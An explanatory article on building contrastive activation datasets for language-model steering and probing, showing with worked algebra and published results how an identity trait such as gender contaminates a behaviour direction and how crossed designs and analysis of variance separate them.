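# Separating behaviour from correlated identity in language model activation datasets

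## What is a contrastive activation dataset?

A contrastive activation dataset consists of texts that show a trait, texts that do not, and the activations, or internal numbers, that a language model computes as it processes both. Researchers average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. They treat this difference, a direction in the model's internal space, as representing the trait. They use it to detect the trait in new text or to make the model show more or less of it.

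Suppose a researcher wants such a direction for deference, the habit of giving way to other people's opinions. She collects two hundred transcripts, half from deferential speakers and half from speakers who hold their ground, then finds that most of the deferential speakers are women and most of the others are men. The subtraction will still give her a direction, but an unknown part of it will represent gender, because the two halves differ in gender as well as deference. The same problem can arise with other behaviours and traits.

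A behavioural trait is something a speaker or model does, such as deferring, lying or flattering. An identity trait is part of who a speaker, user or played character is, such as gender, ethnic group or role. People sometimes disagree about which kind a trait is. Dialect, for example, is a way of speaking, and so a behaviour, but it also marks the speaker as a member of a group. A researcher could reasonably classify it as either, depending on what she wants to use the direction for.

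### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

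Each layer adds its output to the vector already at a token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Here, an activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. A 50-token text therefore yields 1,600 activations in a 32-layer model, and anyone building a dataset has to choose which to keep.

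Because of attention, the activation at a late token can carry information about everything that came before it. If a transcript introduces its speaker as a woman in the first line, the activations on her later words may still reflect her gender, even where anyone could have said those words.

### Difference in means, probes and steering

The usual way to get from activations to a direction is the difference in means. Fix a layer ℓ. Let μ₊(ℓ) be the average activation over the texts with the trait, and μ₋(ℓ) the average over the texts without it. Then

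v(ℓ) = μ₊(ℓ) − μ₋(ℓ).

To score a new text, the researcher multiplies its activation by v(ℓ) entry by entry and sums the products. A higher score means the text is further towards the side with the trait.

When the texts come in matched pairs, v is also the average of the differences within pairs. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that of all the vectors one could add to the activations without the trait, v leaves the smallest average squared distance to their partners with the trait. This is because the mean of a set of points minimises the average squared distance to them. But v is optimal only for the pairs used, so if every pair differs in two ways, v includes both differences.

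A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to tell the two sets of activations apart. The common choice is logistic regression, which assigns a weight to each entry of the activation and adjusts the weights until the weighted sum separates the examples well. The list of weights is itself a direction, which can differ from the difference in means. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explained why with a hypothetical case. True and false statements differ along one direction, and a second feature, which varies independently of truth, lies along another direction that is not at right angles to the first. Logistic regression tilts away from the second feature because this widens the margin between the classes, so it misses the truth direction. The difference in means recovers the truth direction because the second feature has the same average in both classes and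 cancels out in the subtraction. The argument depends on that equal average, which the deference transcripts lack.

Steering uses the vector to change what the model writes. During generation the researcher replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

h + αv,

where a positive α pushes towards the trait and a negative α away from it. Some researchers instead remove from h whatever component lies along v. The size of α has no common scale. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, added the raw vector with α fixed at 2, whereas Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, expressed the push as a fraction of the typical length of an activation at that layer. Coefficients from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

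The evidence on which kind of direction works better is mixed. Im and Li compared several methods on seven multiple-choice behaviours in a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters, and the difference in means steered best on all seven. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction or change, it brought the average probability of the target answer to 86%, compared with 79% for a classifier's direction. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested both detection and steering on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception and for awareness of high stakes, logistic regression detected better and the difference in means steered better. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy, which they attributed partly to the data.

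### Paired answers to the same question

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced an early version of the technique, which took the difference between a model's activations on two prompts, such as one for love and one for hate. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) argued in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* that a single pair gave inconsistent results across behaviours, and used hundreds of pairs instead.

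Their method, contrastive activation addition, starts from multiple-choice questions. One of their questions for corrigibility tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang, and asks whether it consents. Answer (A) consents and answer (B) refuses. The researchers run the model twice on the same question, once with each letter appended, and record the activation at the letter. They subtract the activation for the refusing letter from the activation for the consenting one and average the differences over all the questions:

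v = (1/N) Σ [a(pᵢ, cᵢ⁺) − a(pᵢ, cᵢ⁻)],

where pᵢ is a question, cᵢ⁺ and cᵢ⁻ are its two answer letters, and a is the activation at the chosen layer. To steer, they add v at every token position after the user's prompt.

In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the corrigibility vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. The sycophancy vector had a smaller effect on the average probability of the sycophantic answer, which was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted.

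Panickssery and colleagues argued that changing only the answer, and keeping the rest of the prompt constant, cancels confounding variables. This is right for the wording and topic of the question, which both members of a pair share, but the answer letter differs between them. Activations always separated by whether the token was "A" or "B", while separation by behaviour appeared only about a third of the way up the layers. If the target answer were nearly always (A), the average would keep the letter along with the behaviour.

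Pairs can also consist of whole answers. *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face*, a University of Utah web page, describes sets of minimal pairs in which two answers to the same prompt differ along one behavioural axis but have the same meaning. One set has 994 pairs of concise and verbose answers, and another has 1,000 pairs of formal and informal answers. In a sycophancy pair that Bajwa and Poesio took from earlier work, a professor of geography claims that Bishkek is in Germany. In one answer the assistant agrees, and in the other it says the city is in Kyrgyzstan.

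### Opposed system prompts and the persona vectors pipeline

The other way to build the contrast is to have the model write the texts. The researcher gives the model two system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation, one to show the trait and one to show its opposite. The researcher collects the responses to both, and a second model judges whether each response follows its instruction.

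Chen and colleagues (2025) turned this into an automated procedure, which Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) outlines. They applied it mainly to evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) in two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Later papers that adapted the procedure give its details. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) report the original counts in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, and Wu and Henriksson report the original cut-off. The steps are as follows.

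1. The researcher supplies the name of a trait and a short description of it.
2. A strong general-purpose model writes five pairs of opposed system prompts. When Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, repeated the procedure for empathy, one prompt asked for compassion and genuine care, and its partner for "detachment, focusing only on facts".
3. The same model writes forty questions that give the trait an occasion to appear, together with a scoring guide for the judge. One of the empathy questions concerned a close friend who had just lost a job. Half of the forty questions serve to extract the vector and the other half to evaluate it.
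4. The model under study answers each question under each prompt ten times. With five prompts and twenty extraction questions, that makes 1,000 responses on each side.
5. The judge model scores every response from 0 to 100, and the researcher drops those that do not match their prompt. Wu and Henriksson kept a response only if it scored at least 50 both for the intended trait and for coherence.
6. For each remaining response, the researcher averages the activations over the response tokens, layer by layer, leaving out the system prompt and the question.
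7. She averages these results over all the responses on each side, and subtracts the side without the trait from the side with it. The outcome is one persona vector per layer.

Step 5 filters the responses because models do not always do what the prompt asks. Kocielnik and colleagues left the filter out of their simplified version, so their average included some responses in which the model refused to play the part and said that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who extracted vectors from partially trained models, found the filter indispensable early in training, when much of the output is incoherent. However, the filter can remove more responses from one side than from the other, which may introduce a new imbalance.

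The rule for the negative side varies. Karny and colleagues kept responses to the negative prompt if they scored below 50 for the trait. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) allowed a score of exactly 50 on either side, and went back to the unfiltered responses if fewer than five survived on one of them, which happened only for evil. The numbers of questions and responses vary a good deal more:

| Version | Prompts per side | Questions for extraction | Responses | Filter |
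|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, original | 5 | 20 | 2,000 | judge, cut-off 50 |
| Karny and colleagues | 5 | 40 | 400 | judge, cut-off 50 |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | 5 | 20 | 100 per persona | judge, trait and coherence |
| *Anatomy of Post-Training* | 5 | 240 | 2,400 | judge, cut-off 50 |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | 5 | 12 | 120 | none |

Step 6 leaves out the system prompt because the prompt names the trait. A direction computed with those tokens included might only distinguish the word "compassion" from the word "detachment". The prompt still affects activations on the response tokens through attention, and Bajwa and Poesio's deception pairs depend on this. They used the same unfinished true statement as the assistant's response under two system prompts, one calling the assistant honest and the other deceptive, and recorded activations only on the statement. Because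 its words are identical, any difference in activations must come from the prompt.

*BILLY* (2025) contrasts a role, such as an environmentalist, with a standard helpful assistant, rather than a trait with its opposite. The method is otherwise much the same, but an environmentalist and a standard assistant can differ in opinions, tone and vocabulary at once, and the subtraction keeps every difference that is consistent across the responses.

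### The assumption behind both methods

Paired answers and opposed prompts both rest on the assumption that the two sides differ, on average, only in the target trait. Individual texts may vary in topic, length or the speaker's gender, provided that the variation is the same on both sides. Using the same questions on both sides controls for topic, but not for other differences between the answers.

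Kocielnik and colleagues ran into this when they built a persona vector for risk-taking. Three of their twelve fixed questions were about planning, deadlines and keeping track of tasks, and the risk-seeking responses were spontaneous and unplanned while the cautious ones were organised. The researchers blamed their question set, which they had written for other personality traits; the original procedure would have generated questions for risk. Steering towards risk raised the model's self-reported conscientiousness, even though the risk-seeking texts read as less conscientious. So reading the texts can reveal a confound without showing how it will affect the direction.

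They found a clearer case in directions built from direct instructions for a card game, such as "Flip as many cards as possible". These instructions combine risk with large quantities. After the researchers removed the components for quantity and other surface cues, the directions kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour. Some of what they removed may belong to risk-taking itself, since players take risks in that game by flipping many cards.

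Pairs of whole answers have a similar problem. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of true and false answers to the same questions. The Utah page reports that a classifier using six surface features, including length, hedging and negation, could tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones without seeing the question. The classifier scored 0.715, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A truth direction computed from those pairs could partly be a direction for hedging.

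Anthropic checked its vectors by steering, which means adding them to the model, and the evil vector did make the model talk about unethical acts. This check shows that a vector contains the trait, but not whether it also contains something else. For example, the opposed prompts for deference might lead the model to write its deferential characters as women, if it had learned that association from its training text. The judge would let those responses through because it scores them for deference and coherence and has no instruction to consider gender.

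## Why does a behaviour's direction pick up an accompanying identity?

When a behaviour and an identity tend to occur together in a dataset, the difference in means contains a share of the identity, and a little algebra gives the size of that share. Suppose each activation h is a sum of four parts: a baseline common to all texts, a vector vB that is present when the speaker shows the behaviour, a vector vI that is present when the speaker has the identity, and noise that averages to zero. The average activation over the texts with the behaviour is then

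μ₊ = baseline + vB + P(identity given behaviour) vI,

where P(identity given behaviour) is the share of those texts whose speaker has the identity. The average over the other texts is

μ₋ = baseline + P(identity given no behaviour) vI.

Subtracting one from the other removes the baseline and leaves

v = vB + [P(identity given behaviour) − P(identity given no behaviour)] vI.

The identity drops out only if the two shares are equal, but they don't have to be one half. If 90% of the speakers on both sides are women, gender still cancels. Crossing the two traits, which the next section describes, makes the shares equal by design. The formula also assumes that the two vectors add. If deference shifts the activation further for women than for men, v contains an extra term for that difference.

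Take an activation with only two entries, and let deference be vB = (2, 0) and being a woman vI = (0, 3). Of 100 deferential speakers 80 are women, and of 100 assertive speakers 20 are. The difference between the shares is 0.6, so

v = (2, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 3) = (2, 1.8),

which points about 42° away from vB.

An error this large affects both detection and steering. Ignoring the baseline, which is the same for everyone, a deferential man scores 4 on this direction and an assertive woman scores 5.4, so the woman appears more deferential. If the researcher puts the cut-off halfway between the two groups' averages, at 4.7, the detector misclassifies all 40 speakers who go against the association and correctly classifies the other 160. The researcher could get the same 80% accuracy by ignoring deference and guessing from gender. In steering, adding v once moves an activation all the way from assertive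 to deferential, but also 60% of the way from man to woman.

| Women among deferential speakers | Women among assertive speakers | Measured direction | Angle from vB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | (2, 0) | 0° |
| 55% | 45% | (2, 0.3) | 9° |
| 80% | 20% | (2, 1.8) | 42° |
| 100% | 0% | (2, 3) | 56° |

The angle also depends on how long vI is compared with vB. If being a woman were (0, 20) instead of (0, 3), the slight imbalance in the second row would turn the direction by 45°. So even a weak association can turn the direction by a large angle if the model represents the identity much more strongly than the behaviour.

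### More examples of the same kind do not help

The number of texts does not appear in the formula, so 20,000 transcripts with the same 80/20 association would still give (2, 1.8). A larger sample only reduces the noise in the two averages.

This makes a stable direction easy to mistake for a correct one. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how quickly directions stabilise in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of multiple-choice behaviours. For each dataset, he compared a reference vector computed from 500 pairs of activations with vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs. By 150 pairs, most datasets had an average cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. But the reference came from the same data as the subsets, so it would share any confound. A direction computed from the deference transcripts would pass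 this check too, even though its cosine similarity with vB would stay at 0.74.

Braun also built vectors for the same behaviours from seven prompt formats. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well overall. Successful steering therefore does not identify a unique direction for a behaviour.

If a researcher mislabels a random tenth of the texts on each side, the difference in means shrinks to 80% of its length but keeps its direction, so she can compensate with a larger steering coefficient. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) compared the effects of random errors, wrong labels and added examples of a second behaviour. Only the second behaviour systematically turned the difference in means away from the clean direction and towards its own, and an accompanying identity is a fault of the same kind.

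Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced a topic confound. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, sorted the examples into five topics, and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and in the other about 90% of the examples came from a single topic. They computed the steering vector with a variant of the difference in means that subtracts the average over all the concepts. With the skewed data, the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score, which combines the strength of the concept with fluency and relevance, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. When they removed the topic component from the vector, the score recovered to 0.583. So the topic component caused the loss, and the skewed examples still contained enough information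 about the concept.

### Why a probe is no safer

A probe also picks up gender, even though deference separates the two sides better, because gender helps when deference shows only faintly in the activations. If a transcript could go either way and the speaker is a woman, she is more likely in this dataset to be on the deferential side, and a probe trained for accuracy will use that. Suppose each entry in the 80/20 example has noise with a variance of 1. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier that gives less weight to entries that vary a lot within each side, then yields a direction about 20° from vB, which is better than 42° but still wrong.

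Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved something stronger. A probe can use the accompanying feature even when it gains no accuracy by doing so. They chose conditions that favour a clean probe:

- The target feature and the accompanying feature occupy separate entries of the activation, which stays fixed while the probe trains.
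- The target feature alone is enough to classify every training example correctly.
- The activations are centred on zero, and training picks the probe with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. Logistic regression approaches this solution if it trains for long enough on examples that a linear boundary can separate.
- Among the examples nearest to the clean probe's boundary, the accompanying feature also separates the two sides.

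Under these conditions the widest-margin probe always gives some weight to the accompanying feature, because tilting a deference-only probe slightly towards gender widens its margin. The nearest examples lose some distance from the boundary because deference counts for less, but they gain some because gender also puts them on the correct side. The loss grows with the square of the tilt, while the gain grows in proportion to the tilt, so the gain is larger when the tilt is small enough. Examples further away may also lose distance, but not enough to reduce the margin.

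In a simple example with four speakers, the first entry represents deference and the second represents gender. A mildly deferential woman is at (1, 1.5), a mildly assertive man at (−1, −1.5), a strongly deferential man at (3, −1.5) and a strongly assertive woman at (−3, 1.5). A probe that uses only the first entry classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 1. Tilting it 34° towards gender keeps all four correct and widens the margin to 1.66, so training favours the tilted probe.

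Half of the speakers on each side are women here, so, as in Marks and Tegmark's hypothetical case, the difference in means doesn't pick up gender and only the probe is wrong. In the 80/20 example without noise, the difference in means does pick up gender, but the widest-margin probe recovers vB. The deferential men and assertive women there are as close to the boundary as everyone else, so tilting the boundary wouldn't widen the margin. A researcher can't assume that either method isolates the behaviour, because the difference in means depends on how many speakers of each kind there are, and this kind of probe depends on which speakers are closest to the boundary.

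Kumar and colleagues showed that when the target feature is a single number, the probe uses the accompanying feature only if the condition about borderline cases holds. Real data will often meet this condition, even though one borderline assertive woman could break it. Activations have thousands of entries and datasets often have only a few hundred texts, so some combination of the other entries can usually separate the few examples nearest the boundary. That combination might represent gender, topic, or nothing a person would recognise.

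### Removing a trait with a contaminated direction

Researchers also use probes to delete a trait from activations. In null-space projection, they train a probe for the unwanted trait, remove the component along the probe's direction from every activation, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat. If a probe's direction also captures a trait they want to keep, the procedure removes some of that trait too.

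In the running example's 80/20 data, the difference in means for gender is (1.2, 3), because the women are more often deferential. Removing the component along this vector leaves one dimension, on which deferring shifts a speaker by 1.86 in one direction and being a woman shifts her by 1.11 in the other. Gender therefore still affects the data, now making women look less deferential than men who behave the same way. A second round of removal would eliminate the only remaining dimension.

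Kumar and colleagues proved that this mixing occurs in the first round under their conditions and that later rounds cannot undo it. They then tested the procedure on four datasets without relying on those conditions. Each dataset had a main task and a trait to remove:

| Dataset | Main task | Trait to remove |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | whether one sentence contradicts another | negation words such as "never" |
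| Twitter-PAN16 | whether a tweet mentions another user | the author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | whether a tweet is positive or negative | the author's race |
| Synthetic text | whether a sentence contains a number word | the sentence's length |

They used RoBERTa, an older text encoder much smaller than current language models, for the first three, and summed ready-made word vectors for the synthetic text. They varied the association from none, where the two labels agreed in half of the examples, to nearly complete. For each dataset, they first trained a classifier on examples that all had the same value of the unwanted trait, so the classifier did not use that trait. Removing the trait should therefore have made no difference to the classifier.

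On the synthetic text, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%) at every strength of association, and it fell faster when the association was stronger. On MultiNLI, it fell to chance at every strength except zero. On the two Twitter datasets, it ended below 60%.

These results come from many rounds of removal, and a researcher would normally stop once accuracy on the main task began to drop. Stopping then does not solve the problem either. On the synthetic text, with the labels agreeing in 80% of examples, changing a sentence's length at that stage altered the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, and the classifier relied on length more than it had before the removal.

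Amnesic probing, a common way of interpreting models, has the same fault. A researcher removes a trait from the activations and, if performance on a task drops, concludes that the model was using the trait. Here performance dropped even though the classifier had never used the trait.

### Directions trained without the target

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, investigated how much of an ordinary probe's accuracy might come from accompanying features. They studied 148 kinds of object in ResNet50, an image classifier. For horses, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without. They then collected 50 images without a horse that the probe had classified as horses. Finally, they trained a second probe, using only images without horses, to tell these mistakes apart from ordinary images.

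On new images, half of which contained the object, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on average and the probes trained on mistakes 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two probes' directions for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The directions for a sink and a toilet, two different objects found in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

This is strong evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to whether a direction represents its target. It is weaker evidence about how much of the ordinary direction is wrong, because the second probe learned from images that the first had picked out, so some resemblance between the two probes was likely. For instance, an image of a cow might have been among the mistakes because a cow is shaped like a horse, and shape is reasonable for a horse probe to use.

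Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues avoided this difficulty in a further test by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with random ones. Accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for ordinary probes and from 80% to 54% for the difference in means. Pasted backgrounds look unnatural, which may explain part of the fall, but both methods had clearly relied on the original backgrounds.

They also varied the number of training images from 10 to 250 on each side. The ordinary probes became more accurate with more data, but the difference in means did not. They suggested that one example in a hundred that goes against the association hardly changes an average, whereas a classifier can move its boundary to accommodate it. This gives probes an advantage only where the data contain such exceptions.

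In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) tried to correct a small Llama model that labelled every inference as valid, even the step from "Alice is married to Bob" to "Alice is married to Alice". They took the difference in means between the model's successes and its failures, but success coincided almost perfectly with one answer label, so the vector captured the label. Accuracy rose to 100% when they added the vector only on the kinds of question the model had got wrong, but fell from 99.6% to 40.4% when they added it on questions the model had already answered correctly, because the model now called valid inferences contradictions. A direction from principal component analysis, which finds the line of greatest variation, failed in much the same way, with accuracy at 44.2%. If two traits always occur together in the data,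 changing the extraction method cannot separate them.

### Where the associations come from

Some associations come from the source texts. A dataset built from transcripts, biographies or posts includes whatever links between behaviour and identity exist in them, such as the link between gender and occupation in professional biographies. Language models learn from such text, so the examples they write can contain the same links.

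In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) computed a direction for making people in generated images look older or younger. They had a language model write pairs of prompts, then took the difference in means between the two sides' vectors from the image generator's text encoder, which turns a prompt into vectors that guide the picture. When the pairs were like "a shot of a young woman" and "a shot of an old man", the age direction also changed the person's gender. If every pair has this form, the share of prompts about men differs by 1 between the two sides, and the direction contains the whole gender vector.

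They got a cleaner direction by asking for balanced pairs, such as "young person" and "old person", and averaging only over the tokens for "young" and "old". They showed the improvement in sample pictures but did not measure it. Because they made both changes together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

Prompts can also introduce an association directly. A researcher might collect deferential responses by telling the model to play a nervous junior clerk, and contrasting responses by telling it to play a senior surgeon. The two sets then always differ in the speaker's rank and occupation, so the direction includes those differences in full, along with any difference in the age or gender the model gives each character.

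## How does crossing behaviour with identity separate them?

Crossing two traits means collecting texts for every combination of their values. For deference and gender there are four combinations, or cells: deferential women, deferential men, assertive women and assertive men. The researcher averages the activations within each cell, then compares deferential with assertive speakers separately among women and among men, so gender is constant within each comparison.

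Let m with two indices be the average activation in a cell. The first index is 1 for deferential speakers and 0 for assertive ones, and the second is 1 for women and 0 for men. With the vectors from the previous section, vB = (2, 0) for deference and vI = (0, 3) for being a woman, and a baseline of zero, the cell means are:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | m00 = (0, 0) | m01 = (0, 3) |
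| Deferential | m10 = (2, 0) | m11 = (2, 3) |

The main effect of the behaviour is the average of the two comparisons:

B = ½[(m11 − m01) + (m10 − m00)].

The first difference compares women with women. Both of its terms contain vI once, so the subtraction removes it and leaves vB. The second difference compares men with men. Neither of its terms contains vI, so it also leaves vB. Averaging the two differences gives B = ½[(2, 0) + (2, 0)] = (2, 0), which equals vB. The uncrossed comparison in the previous section gave (2, 1.8).

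The main effect of identity comes from the same four averages:

I = ½[(m11 − m10) + (m01 − m00)] = (0, 3).

A later section describes a published study with the same two-by-two layout, which looks at whether models notice that they are being tested. Crossing removes only the identity that was crossed with the behaviour. Any other consistent difference between the deferential and assertive texts stays in B, so B depends a good deal on how the texts are written, which the next section covers.

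### When deference differs between women and men

The example assumes that deferring shifts the activation by the same vector for everyone. The interaction measures how far this is from true:

(m11 − m01) − (m10 − m00).

The interaction is zero in the table above. If m11 were (3, 3) instead, deferring would shift women by (3, 0) and men by (2, 0). The interaction would then be (1, 0), and the main effect would be (2.5, 0), which matches neither group's shift. This does little harm here because these vectors all point the same way. Steering with B would push slightly too hard for men and not quite hard enough for women.

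The problem is worse when the two groups shift in different directions. If deferring shifts men by (2, 0) and women by (0, 2), B is (1, 1), which is 45° from both. Steering with B moves each group half as far along its own direction as deferring does, and equally far along the other group's. If women instead shift by (−2, 0), B is zero, even though deferring changes everyone's activations.

A researcher should therefore compare the two differences before averaging them. If they point in different directions, she can keep separate directions for women and men. She might also reread the texts, since the deferential men may mostly be keeping quiet while the deferential women apologise, in which case she has labelled two different behaviours "deference".

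Each main effect includes half of the interaction. With m11 = (3, 3), the identity effect becomes (0.5, 3), which tilts about 9° towards deference. Equal cell sizes don't prevent this, because the identity effect is also an average, taken over deferential and non-deferential speakers, and in this example being a woman changes the activation differently when the speaker is deferential.

### Unequal cells and sampling error

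The cells need not be the same size. The 80/20 transcripts from the previous section already contain all four combinations, in unequal numbers. Pooling them weights every text equally, which mixes gender into the direction. Averaging each cell first, then weighting the four means equally, gives the direction (2, 0) from the same 200 transcripts.

The small cells do cost her precision. Suppose each entry of the activation varies between texts in the same cell with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of each entry of B is then

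½√(1/n11 + 1/n01 + 1/n10 + 1/n00),

where each n is the number of texts in a cell.

| Deferential women | Deferential men | Assertive women | Assertive men | Standard error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.14 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 0.18 |
| 95 | 5 | 5 | 95 | 0.32 |

Nearly all the error in the last row comes from the ten texts in the rare cells. Adding thousands more deferential women and assertive men would only reduce it from 0.324 to 0.316, while adding ten more texts to each rare cell would reduce it to about 0.20.

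When the cells are equal in size, crossing does not reduce precision. An ordinary comparison of 100 deferential with 100 assertive texts has the same standard error as the crossed design, 0.14, because every text in a crossed design counts towards both main effects. The interaction's standard error is twice as large, so the researcher needs four times as many texts to estimate it as precisely as B.

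She can also get B from a regression that predicts each entry of the activation from behaviour, identity and their product. The coefficient for behaviour is B if she codes the traits as −½ and +½, but if she codes them as 0 and 1, it is m10 − m00, the effect among men only. If she leaves out the product, the coefficient is a weighted average of the two groups' shifts, with more weight on a group that divides more evenly between deferential and assertive. For example, if m11 = (3, 3), the 100 women divide 90 to 10 and the 100 men divide 50 to 50, the regression without the product gives (2.26, 0) instead of (2.5, 0). Gender cancels in all three versions, but they measure slightly different effects.

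Pairing the texts by scenario reduces the error further. If each scenario, such as a colleague proposing a bad plan, appears in all four cells, then whatever it adds to the activation is roughly the same in the four texts and cancels in the subtraction. The researcher can compute B for each scenario and take the standard error from the spread of those values. The sample size is the number of scenarios, because 200 texts from 50 scenarios are only 50 independent observations.

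The measured interaction will never be exactly zero, even if the true one is. In a model whose activations have 4,096 entries, an error of 0.28 in each entry adds up to a vector of length about 18. The researcher can check whether the measured interaction is only noise by computing it separately on each half of the scenarios. The two resulting vectors would have a cosine similarity near zero if they were pure noise, but would point in a similar direction if the interaction were real.

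Each added two-valued trait doubles the number of cells, so k traits need 2^k cells, which is 8 for three traits, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. Main effects can still be estimated well with many traits. If 320 texts cover five traits with ten texts in each cell, each main effect still compares 160 texts with the other 160. But five traits also have 26 interactions, and someone has to write all 32 kinds of text, including the improbable combinations.

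### Analysis of variance with vectors

Statisticians know this calculation as analysis of variance. They normally apply it to a single number, such as the yield of a field under different combinations of seed and fertiliser, and here it applies to every entry of a vector. It writes each cell mean as a sum:

cell mean = overall mean ± ½B ± ½I ± ¼(interaction).

Each group's mean is the grand mean plus or minus the behaviour effect B, the identity effect I and their interaction. B is added for deferential speakers, I is added for women, and the interaction is added for deferential women and assertive men. Each is subtracted for the remaining groups. The deferential women's mean, m11 = (3, 3), is therefore the sum of the grand mean (1.25, 1.5), B = (1.25, 0), I = (0.25, 1.5) and the interaction (0.25, 0).

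Any four vectors can be written this way, so only the sizes of the terms are evidence about the model. The squared lengths of the last three terms add up to the average squared distance of the cells from the overall mean. In this example, identity makes up 59% of this average, behaviour 40% and the interaction less than 2%, so the two main effects account for almost all the variation between cells.

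In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) tested how well main effects alone approximate real vectors in CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared vector space. To get a vector for an object, they averaged the vectors of captions that paired it with each attribute. They proved that sums of these averages are the closest additive approximation to the original vectors. This holds for any weights on a trait's values, provided the weights don't depend on the other traits. For example, a researcher could weight women at 60% and men at 40% if she did so for both deferential and assertive speakers.

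On one image dataset, 360 of these averaged vectors replaced 28,175 caption vectors, and accuracy in naming both the attribute and the object rose from 7.7% to 11.5%. On a dataset of shoes, accuracy fell from 12.4% to 10.8%.

Their test with photographs of celebrities is closer to the problem of deference and gender. CLIP distinguished blond from dark hair with 87.6% accuracy overall, but only 72.8% in the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and gender. When Trager and colleagues averaged the vector for each hair colour over prompts for both genders, accuracy in the worst group rose to 83.9%, while overall accuracy fell to 85.5%. The same method left a larger gap with birds photographed against land or water. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 45.3% to 64.6%, which was still 23 points below the average. Averaging over a crossed trait can therefore remove most of its influence,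 but doesn't always.

They also showed that averaging can leave out meaning that depends on a combination of words. In the caption "a photo of a green house", the word "house" changes the meaning of "green", because of greenhouses. When they added separate vectors for "green" and "house", averaged over five colours and four objects, an image generator drew a green-coloured house rather than a greenhouse. Most of the greenhouse meaning was in the interaction between the two words. With four objects, the average for "green" still contains about a quarter of anything peculiar to houses. A two-by-two design averages over only two identities, so B keeps half of anything peculiar to deferential women.

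A follow-up, *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions* (Trager, Achille and colleagues, 2024), gives a condition for interactions to be absent from the final vector, which a model uses to compute the probabilities of its possible outputs. Suppose deference makes "sorry" four times as likely relative to "no" as the next word, and being a woman makes it one and a half times as likely. If the traits act independently on this choice, together they make it six times as likely. The paper proves that the effects multiply in this way exactly when the interaction doesn't affect the choice between the two words. If the true figure is ten, the final vectors must contain an interaction. If the effects multiply for a wide enough range of word pairs, the interaction vector is zero.

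*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2024) applies the same decomposition inside transformers, with a token's position as one factor and the text it came from as the other. It splits each activation into an overall mean, an average effect of position, an average effect of the text, and a remainder. On web text, the position component had a relative size of 0.84 in GPT-2 but only 0.14 in Llama 2, so the balance between components in one model is a poor guide to the balance in another. Each cell (one position in one text) contains a single activation, so the remainder combines the interaction between position and text with everything else about that token. A dataset with many texts per cell can separate the interaction from the rest.

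Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, studied the interactions themselves. In a typical prompt, a conference ran from January to March, which was the same length of time as from May to a month the model had to supply. They varied the three months independently, which gives 1,728 combinations, and repeated this for ten versions with different names, nouns and dates. These had the same number of tokens in every version, so each month always came at the same position. From the activations at the last token, they computed an overall mean, three main effects and four interactions. No main effect can give the answer, because any single month is compatible with every answer.

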